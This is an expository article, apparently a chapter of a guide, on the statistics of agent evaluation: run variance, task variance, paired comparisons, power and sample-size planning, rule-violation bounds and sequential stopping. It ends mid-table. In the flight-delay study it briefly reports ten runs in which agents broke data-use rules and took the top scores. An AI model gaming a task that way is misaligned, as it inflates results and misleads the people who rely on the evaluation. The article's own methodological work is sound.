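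The gap tends to grow as evaluators add passes. The standard deviation, which is the typical distance between one pass and the average, doesn't have this problem:

| Model | Scaffold | Mean and standard deviation at the suggested temperature | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
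| | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairs. The increases in variation could be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten passes is imprecise. The drop of 11 to 15 points in DeepSWE-preview's score is far too large to be chance. Evaluators who choose temperature 0 to make a test repeatable may therefore measure a worse agent than the one people use and still not get a repeatable test.

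An average over many tasks also hides how much the results on individual tasks vary between runs. AgentLens, a benchmark by Podivilov and colleagues, has 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and a mildly rude simulated user. The team ran an agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on each of the 32 combinations. The agent passed the automatic checks in all five runs on 15 combinations, in none on one, and in only some on the other 16.

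The overall quality score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the team takes this as a sign that a small test set is stable enough. But that score averages six measures, and the pass counts for the 32 combinations imply that the pass rate alone would have a standard deviation of about 6 points from one run of the test set to the next. The team attributes 60.5% of the variation in the quality score to the automatic checks, so the main cause was whether the agent finished the job. Judge scores accounted for the rest, although they vary partly because the runs themselves differ.

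Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied one task in much more depth. An agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the chance that the program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. They combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six agents 52 times. The agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same agent was 0.0107, so scores varied more between identical runs than the averages did between agents. If a team had compared two scaffolds on the same model with three runs each, the weaker scaffold would have scored higher in 28% to 44% of cases.

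Those figures leave out ten runs in which the agent broke the rules about which data it could use. These ten runs included the seven highest scores of all 312. Including them raises the typical standard deviation to 0.0133, so some of the apparently random variation between runs in an unaudited test may come from occasional cheating.

### The variance of an average score

A benchmark score is usually steadier than a score on one task, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. A short derivation shows how much steadier it is, assuming *M* tasks with *n* independent runs each, as in the customer-service example.

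1. On a task with true success rate *p*ᵢ, a single run has a variance of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). The variance is largest at 50% and zero if the agent always or never succeeds. The observed success rate over *n* runs has a variance of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*.
2. The *within-task variance* is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over the tasks. For a fixed set of tasks, the variance of the average score is the within-task variance divided by *Mn*.
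3. A different set of tasks would have had different true success rates. If the tasks are random draws from a larger population, the *between-task variance* is the variance of the true success rates in that population. It adds the between-task variance divided by *M*.

The two contributions add up, because luck in the choice of tasks is independent of luck in the runs:

variance of the score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / *n*) / *M*

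The standard error is the square root of this. More tasks reduce both parts, but more runs per task reduce only the second.

In the example, the four task scores are 100%, 80%, 40% and 0%. Their variance is 0.197, which already includes both parts, because luck in the runs causes some of the differences between the scores. Dividing by four tasks and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.222, or about 22 points. Treating the 20 runs as independent tasks would give √(0.55 × 0.45 / 20) = 0.111, or about 11 points. This is half the correct figure, because five runs of the address correction provide little information about how the agent would handle some other request.

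Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the same mistake with a simulation of 20 tasks and 20 runs per task. They drew each task's true success rate at random between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.4825, with a standard error of 0.073 if the calculation accounted for which runs shared a task and 0.025 if it treated all 400 runs as independent. When they added runs, up to 100 per task, the smaller standard error kept falling while the larger one hardly changed. An evaluator who relied on the smaller one could therefore become more confident about the agent's general ability just by repeating the same tasks.

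The mistake also occurs in published formulas. Mustahsan and colleagues print the formula for independent runs. They ran GPT-4o 64 times on each of the 53 easiest GAIA questions, and it scored 22.7%. The printed formula would give a margin of about 1.4 points either way. They report an interval of 14.0% to 31.4%, a margin of 8.7 points, which fits a calculation from the question averages. Their interval is therefore sound, but a reader who used the printed formula would get one about six times too narrow.

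### These tasks, or tasks like these?

The size of the error depends on what the score is meant to measure. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a guide for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the tasks in the test set, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the larger population of similar tasks. The error in benchmark accuracy comes only from variation between runs of the same task, so enough repeats can make it as small as the evaluator likes. The error in generalized accuracy also includes variation between tasks, which repeats don't reduce.

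From the runs in the example, the within-task variance is about 0.125 and the between-task variance about 0.172. With different numbers of runs, the standard errors would be:

| Runs per task | Error for these four tasks | Error for tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 points | 27 points |
| 5 | 8 points | 22 points |
| 20 | 4 points | 21 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 21 points |

The 11-point uncertainty from treating all runs as independent is too large for the score on these four tasks and too small for the score on similar tasks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the guide, says that the usual formula also gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy on ordinary question tests. It adds that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

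The difference is also considerable on large benchmarks. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% over ten passes through 500 tasks in R2E-Gym. The standard error is about 0.5 points if that average is used to estimate performance on those same tasks, and about 1.6 points if it is used to estimate performance on similar software problems.

A developer checking whether an update damaged performance on a fixed regression set needs the smaller error. A shop that wants to know how an agent will handle its customers needs the larger one, as does a researcher who claims that one model is better at customer service than another.

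The larger error, which includes differences between tasks, is better read as a minimum for claims that go beyond the test set. Benchmark authors choose their tasks by hand, so the population those tasks are meant to represent is hypothetical. Leaving out the between-task part doesn't solve this problem, because that would mean assuming that any other set of tasks would have been exactly as hard on average, which is even less plausible.

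### Intraclass correlation

Two agents can have the same score but very different mixtures of the two variances. Mustahsan and colleagues describe the mixture with the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), a measure that medical researchers and psychologists use to check whether repeated measurements agree:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

An ICC of 1 means each task ends the same way on every run, and an ICC of 0 means all tasks have the same true success rate. In the customer-service example, the ICC is about 0.58.

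The ICC also determines how much repeated runs add to an estimate of performance on similar tasks. Running one task *n* times gives as much information for that estimate as 1 / (ICC + (1 − ICC)/*n*) single runs on different tasks. GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.561 on the easiest GAIA questions, so 64 runs of one question gave about as much information as 1.8 single runs on different questions.

The researchers ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on every GAIA question and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. The within-task variances in the last column follow from their other figures:

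| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Between-task variance | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.185 | 0.054 |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.119 | 0.061 |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.187 | 0.064 |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.043 |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.160 | 0.094 |
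| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.174 | 0.063 |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

Judging by the within-task variances, GPT-4o seems to have been more consistent than GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions. It failed almost every run at that level, so repeated runs of a question usually ended the same way. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent on these questions, because its ICC is twice as high. But GPT-4o's ICC is low because its success rate barely differed between questions. On FRAMES, GPT-5 has both the lower ICC and the higher within-task variance, so it was less consistent there.

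They also recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves as well. Under this rule, evaluators would not trust GPT-5's 14-point lead on FRAMES. Whether that lead is real depends on the standard error of the difference, and a low ICC doesn't necessarily increase that error. The ICC is useful for planning repeats, but evaluators should report the within-task variance next to it when they describe an agent's consistency.

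Agent tasks often have a high ICC. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran four models on GAIA, with ten runs per task and model at each setting. With few exceptions, the runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. An evaluator can learn little about small differences between agents from such tasks, however often the agents attempt them.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

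Much of the uncertainty in a single agent's score comes from how hard the tasks in the test set happen to be. When two agents attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison removes the part of this uncertainty that their scores share. The evaluator subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each task and calculates the standard error from the differences. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), from which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka take their approximations, recommends this method for language models.

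Suppose a second agent attempts the four customer-service tasks:

| Task | First agent | Second agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
| C | 40% | 100% | 60 points |
| D | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
| Average | 55% | 85% | 30 points |

The four differences vary much less than the scores do, so the difference of 30 points has a standard error of 13 points. Ignoring the pairing and combining the standard errors of the two averages would give 27 points. Pairing reduces the standard error a lot when the same tasks are hard for both agents, but it doesn't remove the random variation in each agent's own runs.

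To compare two agents with one run per task, evaluators can use McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. It ignores the tasks on which both agents succeed or both fail. If only the first agent succeeds on *a* tasks and only the second on *b*, the test statistic is (|*a* − *b*| − 1)² / (*a* + *b*), and a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the agents were equally good. With *a* = 8 and *b* = 20 it is 4.3, which is statistically significant. With several runs per task, evaluators can use a paired bootstrap. They resample the tasks with replacement many times and measure how much the difference between the agents varies. Each time a task is drawn, all its runs from both agents must be included.

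A small paired error may also mean that a source of variation has been left out. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of the base and fine-tuned Qwen models on Thinkingbox's 104 travel-booking tasks, the gain is 9.3 points, with a reported standard error of 1.1 points. That error is remarkably small, given that the two scores have standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. Pairing could explain it, but run noise alone gives the same figure. The scores and their errors imply within-task variances of about 0.143 for the base version and 0.112 for the fine-tuned one. With 20 runs per task, the benchmark's usual number, the standard error from run noise is √((0.143 + 0.112) / (20 × 104)) = 0.011, or 1.1 points.

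The same calculation reproduces the reported errors for all five business scenarios. The errors of the gains therefore appear to leave out variation between tasks, although the errors of the scores in the same table include it. The errors of the gains support the claim that training helped on these 104 tasks. For a claim about other booking requests, the error should also account for training having helped on some tasks and hurt on others. That error would probably lie between 1.1 points and 4.8 points, the error of an unpaired comparison. The gain of 9.3 points is more than eight times the lower figure but less than twice the higher one.

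### Related tasks

The variance formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which isn't true when a benchmark has several versions of one idea. AgentLens, for instance, has 32 combinations but only 16 scenarios. An agent that can't handle a scenario with a polite user will often fail with a rude one too.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for this situation. They treat a group of related tasks much as the earlier calculation treats the runs of one task. If the groups are equally large, the evaluator can average the scores within each group and calculate the standard error from those averages. Suppose tasks A and B of the example are variations on one order, and C and D on another. The group averages are 90% and 20%, and the standard error rises from 22 to 35 points. Two groups are too few for a reliable estimate of the error, but an increase is typical. Related tasks usually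 succeed or fail together, so a calculation that ignores the groups makes the score look too certain.

### Small test sets and Bayesian models

Evaluators usually calculate a 95% confidence interval by going about two standard errors above and below the score. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Luettgau and colleagues object that agent tests often have too few tasks for this, since a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. Their rule of thumb is that the conventional methods need 20 to 30 data points per group. Milletarì and Kundu cite a stricter position paper, in whose title Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points.

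The comparison of the two customer-service agents has only four differences, too few to estimate their spread reliably. Two standard errors around the average difference of 30 points give an interval from about 5 to 55 points, which makes the second agent seem clearly better. The *t*-distribution allows for the uncertainty in the spread and gives an interval from −11 to 71 points, so the second agent may not be better at all. Even this correction assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

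The approximation fails completely for a single task with no failed runs. The agent succeeded at Task A in all five runs, so the estimated variance is zero and the interval extends from 100% to 100%. Yet an agent with a true success rate of 80% could easily produce the same result.

Bayesian methods avoid this by starting from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the test. The data then update the prior to a *posterior*, which describes how plausible each rate is afterwards. If all success rates are equally plausible at first, five successes in five runs give a posterior average of 86% and a 95% credible interval from 54% to 99.6%. The posterior also gives a 74% chance that the true rate is above 80%, which is more directly useful than a standard error to a company that requires a minimum success rate. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends this method from success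 and failure to rubrics with several grades.

HiBayES, a framework Luettgau and colleagues developed at the UK AI Security Institute, goes further and estimates the success rates of all tasks together. It assumes that the rates of related tasks come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the data. This moves each task's estimate towards the average, and more so when the task has few runs. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

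A simplified version works for the four tasks. With an average of 55% and an ICC of 0.58, the common distribution carries about as much weight as 0.73 extra runs per task. Task A's estimate becomes (5 + 0.73 × 0.55) / (5 + 0.73), or 94%, and task D's becomes 7%. A full Bayesian model would also account for the uncertainty in the average and the ICC, which is large with only four tasks.

Such models are usually criticised because someone has to choose the prior, and with little data that choice affects the estimate. The same five runs of task A give 86% if all success rates are treated as equally plausible beforehand, and 94% with the common distribution. Luettgau and colleagues reply that readers can criticise a stated prior, whereas the assumptions behind a *t*-test often go unnoticed. They recommend using weak priors and checking what results the model predicts before it is fitted to any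 data. The models also take more skill to fit and check. A common distribution with a single peak in the middle does not suit GAIA, where most success rates are close to 0 or 1, so Luettgau and colleagues recommend a model that allows for both extremes.

Their rules for comparing models are less convincing. They treat two models as different if the credible intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. The condition for a difference is stricter than it needs to be, and it gives up the advantage of pairing. The condition for equivalence can treat very different agents as equivalent. Suppose the interval for one agent's success rate is 55% to 65%, and the interval for a barely tested agent's is 30% to 90%. The first interval lies inside the second, but the agents could differ by 30 points. An interval for the difference avoids both problems. The evaluator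 could then claim that two agents are equivalent only if the whole interval lay within a range of differences too small to matter.

Some evidence suggests that hierarchical Bayesian models help when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a very strong prior would also make them stable. The study reports less bias for the Bayesian models only on question tests.

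*HiBayES* works directly with logs from the Inspect framework, so evaluators who already use Inspect can try the method without much new software. A paired comparison with ordinary standard errors is usually enough for a test set of several hundred independent tasks. The Bayesian model is worth the extra work when there are only a few dozen tasks in several related groups, provided the evaluator publishes the prior and shows how the result changes with a different one.

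## How many repeats a claim needs

Evaluators should decide what they want to claim before they choose the number of runs, because five runs per task can be more than enough for one claim and far too few for another. On 500 tasks, five runs each would easily show that one agent is 10 points better than another. But an agent that kept every rule in five conversations could still break a rule in a third of all its conversations.

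### One agent beats another on this test set

Suppose two agents attempt the same 500 tasks and one scores 2 points higher. The evaluator may report a real difference when there is none, or miss a real one. By convention, a difference is *statistically significant* if two equally good agents would differ by at least that much in fewer than 5% of comparisons. *Power* is the chance that a real difference of a given size is found to be significant, and evaluators usually aim for 80%.

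Bjarnason and colleagues use these two conventions to work out how many passes each agent needs. A pass is one run of every task, and σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score across passes.

1. If each agent makes *n* passes, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*).
2. The difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
3. For 80% of results to exceed that threshold, the true difference δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, so δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ√(2/*n*).
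4. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ².

On SWE-bench Verified, σ ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The formula then gives these numbers of passes per agent:

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the median σ, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 passes per agent, or 9,000 runs for both agents. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. Raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the 9 passes to 15.

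With one pass per agent and the same σ, a real gain of 2 points would be significant only about 16% of the time, and the worse agent would score higher 17% of the time. A significant result would also exaggerate the gain, because only differences above 4.2 points would be significant.

Evaluators who compare many agents need a stricter significance threshold. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level. Dividing 5% by 45 gives a threshold of about 0.1%. At that threshold, establishing a 2-point gain takes 20 passes per agent. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) reanalysed a benchmark of "skills", folders of instructions that an agent reads when a task calls for them. Five results met the benchmark's own criterion for a helpful skill, but none remained significant after correction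 for the number of tests.

The formula assumes that σ is known and equal for both agents, that passes are independent, and that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues found no clear departure from a bell curve in 11 of their 12 groups, although ten passes would reveal only a large departure. An evaluator with one pass per agent can't measure σ, so the table entries that call for one pass are useful only to someone who knows σ from earlier tests.

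σ also depends on the size of the test set. With 50 tasks of the same kind it would be about 4.7 points, and a 2-point gain would take 89 passes. That is about 4,450 runs per agent, almost the same as nine passes through 500 tasks.

### An agent scores 35% on tasks of this kind

Nine passes support a claim only about those 500 tasks. For a claim about other similar tasks, the variance formula also includes the variation between tasks, which repeats don't reduce.

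Suppose an agent scores 35% on 500 tasks with a σ of 1.5 points. The variance of a single run on a random task is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Of this, 0.015² × 500 = 0.1125 is within-task variance, and the remaining 0.115 is between-task variance. The standard error is then:

| Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1.7 points |
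| 10 | 5,000 | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | | 1.5 points |

The first extra run per task lowers the standard error by about 0.3 points, while all runs beyond the tenth combined lower it by less than 0.1. An evaluator who wants a standard error of 1 point needs more tasks.

Comparisons between agents have a similar limit. Suppose a new agent is better than the old one on some tasks and worse on others, and the true differences have a standard deviation of 27 points across tasks. Nine passes with each agent would probably be enough to detect a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks. A claim that the new agent is also better on similar tasks outside the test set would require a gain of about 4 points, or 3.4 points even with unlimited passes.

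*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) calculates the power of an experiment in which language models revised their own scaffolds (the paper's "harnesses"). Across 27 independent series of revisions, the change in score had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, and the design had 80% power to detect an average gain of about 6.5 points. Unlimited repeats of each test would have lowered this only to about 5.9 points, although that figure depends on an untested assumption about run noise. If the noise were twice as large as assumed, more of the variation would have come from the runs, and unlimited repeats would have lowered the detectable gain to 2.1 points. More series would also have lowered it, but each cost $671 on average.

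To support a claim about a training method, evaluators have to repeat the training as well as the tests, because testing one trained agent more often doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. An early draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reported 0 successes out of 14 after a certain training update. When the researchers repeated the update with five random seeds, the success rate ranged from 0 to 86%.

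### An agent is consistent

Evaluators need at least *k* runs per task to estimate pass^k, because the formula counts groups of *k* runs that all succeeded. With exactly *k* runs there is only one group, so each task scores either 0 or 1.

Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the estimate. For a task with a true success rate of 80%, pass^5 is about 33%, and their formula gives these typical errors:

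| Runs per task | Typical error for one task | Typical error for the average of 100 such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 points | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 29 points | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 19 points | 1.9 points |

Going from five to ten runs per task reduces the variance of the pass^5 estimate by more than half, because ten runs contain 252 different groups of five. It therefore makes sense to plan about 2*k* runs per task when pass^k is the main result.

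The number of tasks also matters, especially when few tasks have a perfect record. Chai and colleagues recalculated their Chinese chess results for 1,000 random selections of the 119 positions. With 10 positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 was zero in 50.6% of the selections and GPT-5.5's in 75.5%, although both models had won all three games on some positions in the full set. For Gemini's pass@1, 95% of the values fell between 3.3% and 43.3% with 10 positions, and between 19.7% and 24.3% with 100.

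The second range overstates the precision, because any 100 of the 119 positions make up most of the full set. Treating the positions as a sample from a larger population gives an interval of about 16% to 28% for Gemini's pass@1 on similar positions.

Even on the full set, pass^3 can depend on a single position. Qwen 3.7 Max won 6.2% of its games and Mistral Large 3 won 0.8%, but both have a pass^3 of 0.8% because each won all three games on only one position. Chai and colleagues report no metric with *k* above 3 and say that three games are too few to extrapolate from.

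A perfect record on one task is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives a lower 95% limit of 83.2% for the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. An agent with a success rate of 83.2% would have a pass^20 of only 2.5%. Twenty runs per task can give a useful average pass^20 over several hundred tasks, but they aren't enough to identify which of those tasks the agent solves reliably.

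### An agent rarely breaks a rule

If an agent breaks a rule in a share *v* of its runs, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent runs is (1 − *v*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *v* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*v* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Runs without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A shop with 10,000 conversations a month could therefore still have 100 violations a month after 300 clean test runs, or 10 after 3,000. A single violation in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. A grader that misses violations also raises the limit, and one that detects only half of them doubles it.

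Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur calculates that if certification requires 299 clean trials, a system with a 1% rate of harm has less than a 5% chance of being wrongly certified. Showing that the rate is 0.5% instead of 1% takes more trials, because a clean result could plausibly come from either rate. A clean result becomes ten times as likely at 0.5% as at 1% only after 458 trials. A run of 520 clean trials hardly distinguishes a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%.

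These calculations assume that trials are roughly independent, but repeats of the same task often aren't. Suppose one kind of request, making up 1 in 20 requests, always makes the agent break a rule, and the others never do. A test with 300 different requests would almost certainly include some of that kind. A test that runs 20 random requests 15 times each also has 300 runs, but it has a 36% chance of including none of them, in which case the agent won't break the rule in any run.

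The limit of 1% still holds for the agent's average violation rate on those 20 requests. For similar requests, it is safer to count the 15 runs of each request as a single run, which gives a limit of 14%. The right limit for similar requests is usually between 1% and 14%, but a test without violations gives no information about how violations cluster.

Suppose the shop in the customer-service example repairs its agent and then sees no violations in five runs of each of the four tasks. The violation rate on these tasks could still be as high as 14%. The rate on similar requests could be as high as 53%, the same limit as for four independent runs, because only four tasks were tested.

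Evaluators can learn more from each run by making violations more likely. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that draws harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If one attempt with it draws no harmful behaviour, that gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from prompts that each have a 0.1% chance of causing harm in an unsafe system. The shop could, for example, instruct its simulated customers to push for improper refunds. This would measure how well the agent resists pressure, but the shop would still need ordinary conversations to estimate how often the agent breaks rules in normal use.

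### A pilot before the full run

A *pilot* is a small test run before the main one. It can reveal broken tasks and crashing containers, and it gives an estimate of σ for the formula.

A few complete passes give a poor estimate of σ. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) ran most models eight times through 570 business tasks and notes that a standard deviation estimated from eight passes is itself uncertain by about 27%. If an evaluator estimates σ as 1.5 points and the true value is within 27% of that, detecting a 2-point gain could take from 5 to 15 passes.

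Comparing two runs of the same task works better. If the success rate on a task is *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so half the share of tasks with disagreeing results estimates the within-task variance. For example, if 100 randomly chosen tasks are each run twice and the results disagree on 22 of them, the within-task variance is about 0.11, and σ for the full set of 500 tasks is √(0.11/500), or 1.5 points. This estimate of σ is uncertain by only about 9%, and it takes 200 runs instead of the 4,000 in eight full passes.

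Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, recommends setting δ, the gain that the main test has to detect, to the smallest improvement that would justify preferring one agent, given the cost and the risks. The pilot shouldn't determine δ, because a small pilot can easily show a gain of 8 points when the true gain is 3, and a main test planned around 8 points would then be too small.

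*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) describes a study designed to detect effects of at least 10 percentage points. The researchers used two pilots to develop their method and estimate how much results varied, then calculated that 110 tasks with two runs each would give 91% power on both main measures together. For an effect of 5 points, the power would have been only 29%. They left the pilot runs out of the final estimate. People are more likely to start a large study after a lucky pilot, so including the pilot would carry that luck into the result.

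### Checking the results along the way

Evaluators can save money by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. But an ordinary significance test assumes they fixed the number of runs in advance. If they test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, they are more likely to get one by chance.

Three studies measured how often this happens when there is no real difference. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated tests of useless skills, *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated comparisons of robot-control programs, and *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated agents playing card games. Each ordinary test or interval should have given a false result about 5% of the time.

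| Study | When the evaluator checks | False claims of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* | Every 100 attempts, up to 1,200 | 16% |
| Chettupalli and Dingari | Every 10 tasks | 10% to 20% |
| Chettupalli and Dingari | Every task | 20% to 35% |
| *AV-AIVAT* | Continuously, up to 5,000 hands | 61% |

Repeating a whole test until the result looks good causes the same problem. If the standard deviation between passes is 1.5 points, reporting the best of five passes adds about 1.7 points to the score on average. Chettupalli and Dingari found that a useless skill would have a 42% chance of being accepted within 20 submissions, even if each individual test was valid.

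Choosing the best of many candidates has a similar effect. In the robot study, picking the best of 27 scores, each from 100 attempts, overstated performance by 9.8 points. Two versions of a program had scored 53% and 48%, but both scored 46% when the researchers retested them with fresh random seeds. Evaluators who select a winner this way therefore need new runs to estimate its score.

The simplest valid way to check results early is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the 5% significance level equally among them. With five planned checks, the evaluator would stop early only if a result was significant at the 1% level.

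Other tests let the evaluator check the results after every task. Chettupalli and Dingari use a *betting test*, in which the evaluator opens an account with 1 dollar and bets that the new agent is better. In a simple version, the account grows by 25% on each task that only the new agent solves, shrinks by 25% on each task that only the old agent solves, and otherwise stays the same. If the agents are equally good, the bet is fair, and the chance that the account ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can stop as soon as the account reaches 20 dollars and claim a difference, with a false-claim rate of at most 5%.

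If the new agent has won 20 tasks and the old one 5, the account contains 1.25²⁰ × 0.75⁵ = 20.6 dollars, and the evaluator can stop. With a fixed number of tasks, McNemar's test would have needed only 18 against 7. The betting method requires a larger lead because it lets the evaluator check the results at any time.

The guarantee holds only if evaluators run tasks in random order, average repeated runs of one task and count them as a single bet, and run both agents at the same time. When the simulated evaluator instead compared new runs with an outdated stored result for the old agent, every stopping rule led to false claims in 65% to 99% of tests.

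A *confidence sequence* applies the same idea to intervals. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated reliability only if the number of queries is fixed in advance, while a confidence sequence has it whenever the evaluation stops. Some versions are only approximately reliable. In the card-game simulations, one type led to no false claims over 5,000 hands, but an approximate type led to them in 10.4% of cases.

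Such tests can finish quickly. With Claude Haiku 5.5, Chettupalli and Dingari's test accepted two helpful skills after 28 and 52 tasks. But early stopping can't make up for too few tasks. On public data with 10 paired results per skill, their betting tests accepted no skills.

Evaluators who want a precise score rather than proof of a difference can stop testing when the credible interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a UK AI Security Institute tool that does this within the Inspect framework. It stops testing an item or a whole group of items when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. It can also stop when further runs hardly narrow the interval, as happens after a few runs per task in the 500-task example. If the measured success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider to avoid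 stopping before a rare success can appear.

In nine trials with about 200 items and ten runs each, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. The scores differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average, on a 100-point scale. The trials used exam questions and writing tasks, so the savings on agent tasks may differ. Comparing the shortened tests with the full ones also doesn't show how often the intervals contain the true success rate. The method requires items in random order, but Inspect doesn't shuffle them by default.

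### What leaderboards and model reports do

Repeats are still uncommon on many leaderboards. Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires five attempts at each of its 89 tasks, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard mostly has one attempt per task (Ndzomga, 2026, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*). Most papers on software agents also report a single pass.

The formula shows what such designs can detect. Assuming the same within-task variance as in the 500-task example, these are the smallest gains that two agents' scores would reveal with 80% power:

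| Test | Tasks | Runs per task | Detectable gain on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 50 | 1 | 19 points |
| Chinese chess positions | 119 | 3 | 7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5 | 6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, single pass | 500 | 1 | 6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 | 10 | 2 points |
| Thinkingbox | 507 | 20 | 1.3 points |

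Five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task therefore give about the same precision as one pass through 500 tasks. Agents that succeed on more than 90% of tasks vary less from run to run, so smaller gains would be detectable among them.

Developers describe repeats differently in their model reports. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports in which a model had no or almost no successes. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted challenges and gave the model 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge.

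These zeros support very different claims. If a model fails all 30 independent attempts at a challenge, its success rate on that challenge could still be almost 10%. After five failed attempts, it could be 45%. A determined attacker could make far more attempts than either test. Some reports give a result of 0% without the number of attempts or the rounding rule, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the success rate.

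## What an evaluation costs and how to spend a budget

Budgets often run out before an evaluator has made as many runs as a claim requires. The cost of testing one agent on *M* tasks with *n* runs each is

total = *M* × *n* × (model + environment + grading) + log reading + *M* × task writing,

where the items in brackets are costs per run. Suppose a shop has 100 customer-service tasks written and runs its agent five times on each. With invented but plausible prices, the bill looks like this:

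| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 500 runs × $1.50 | $750 |
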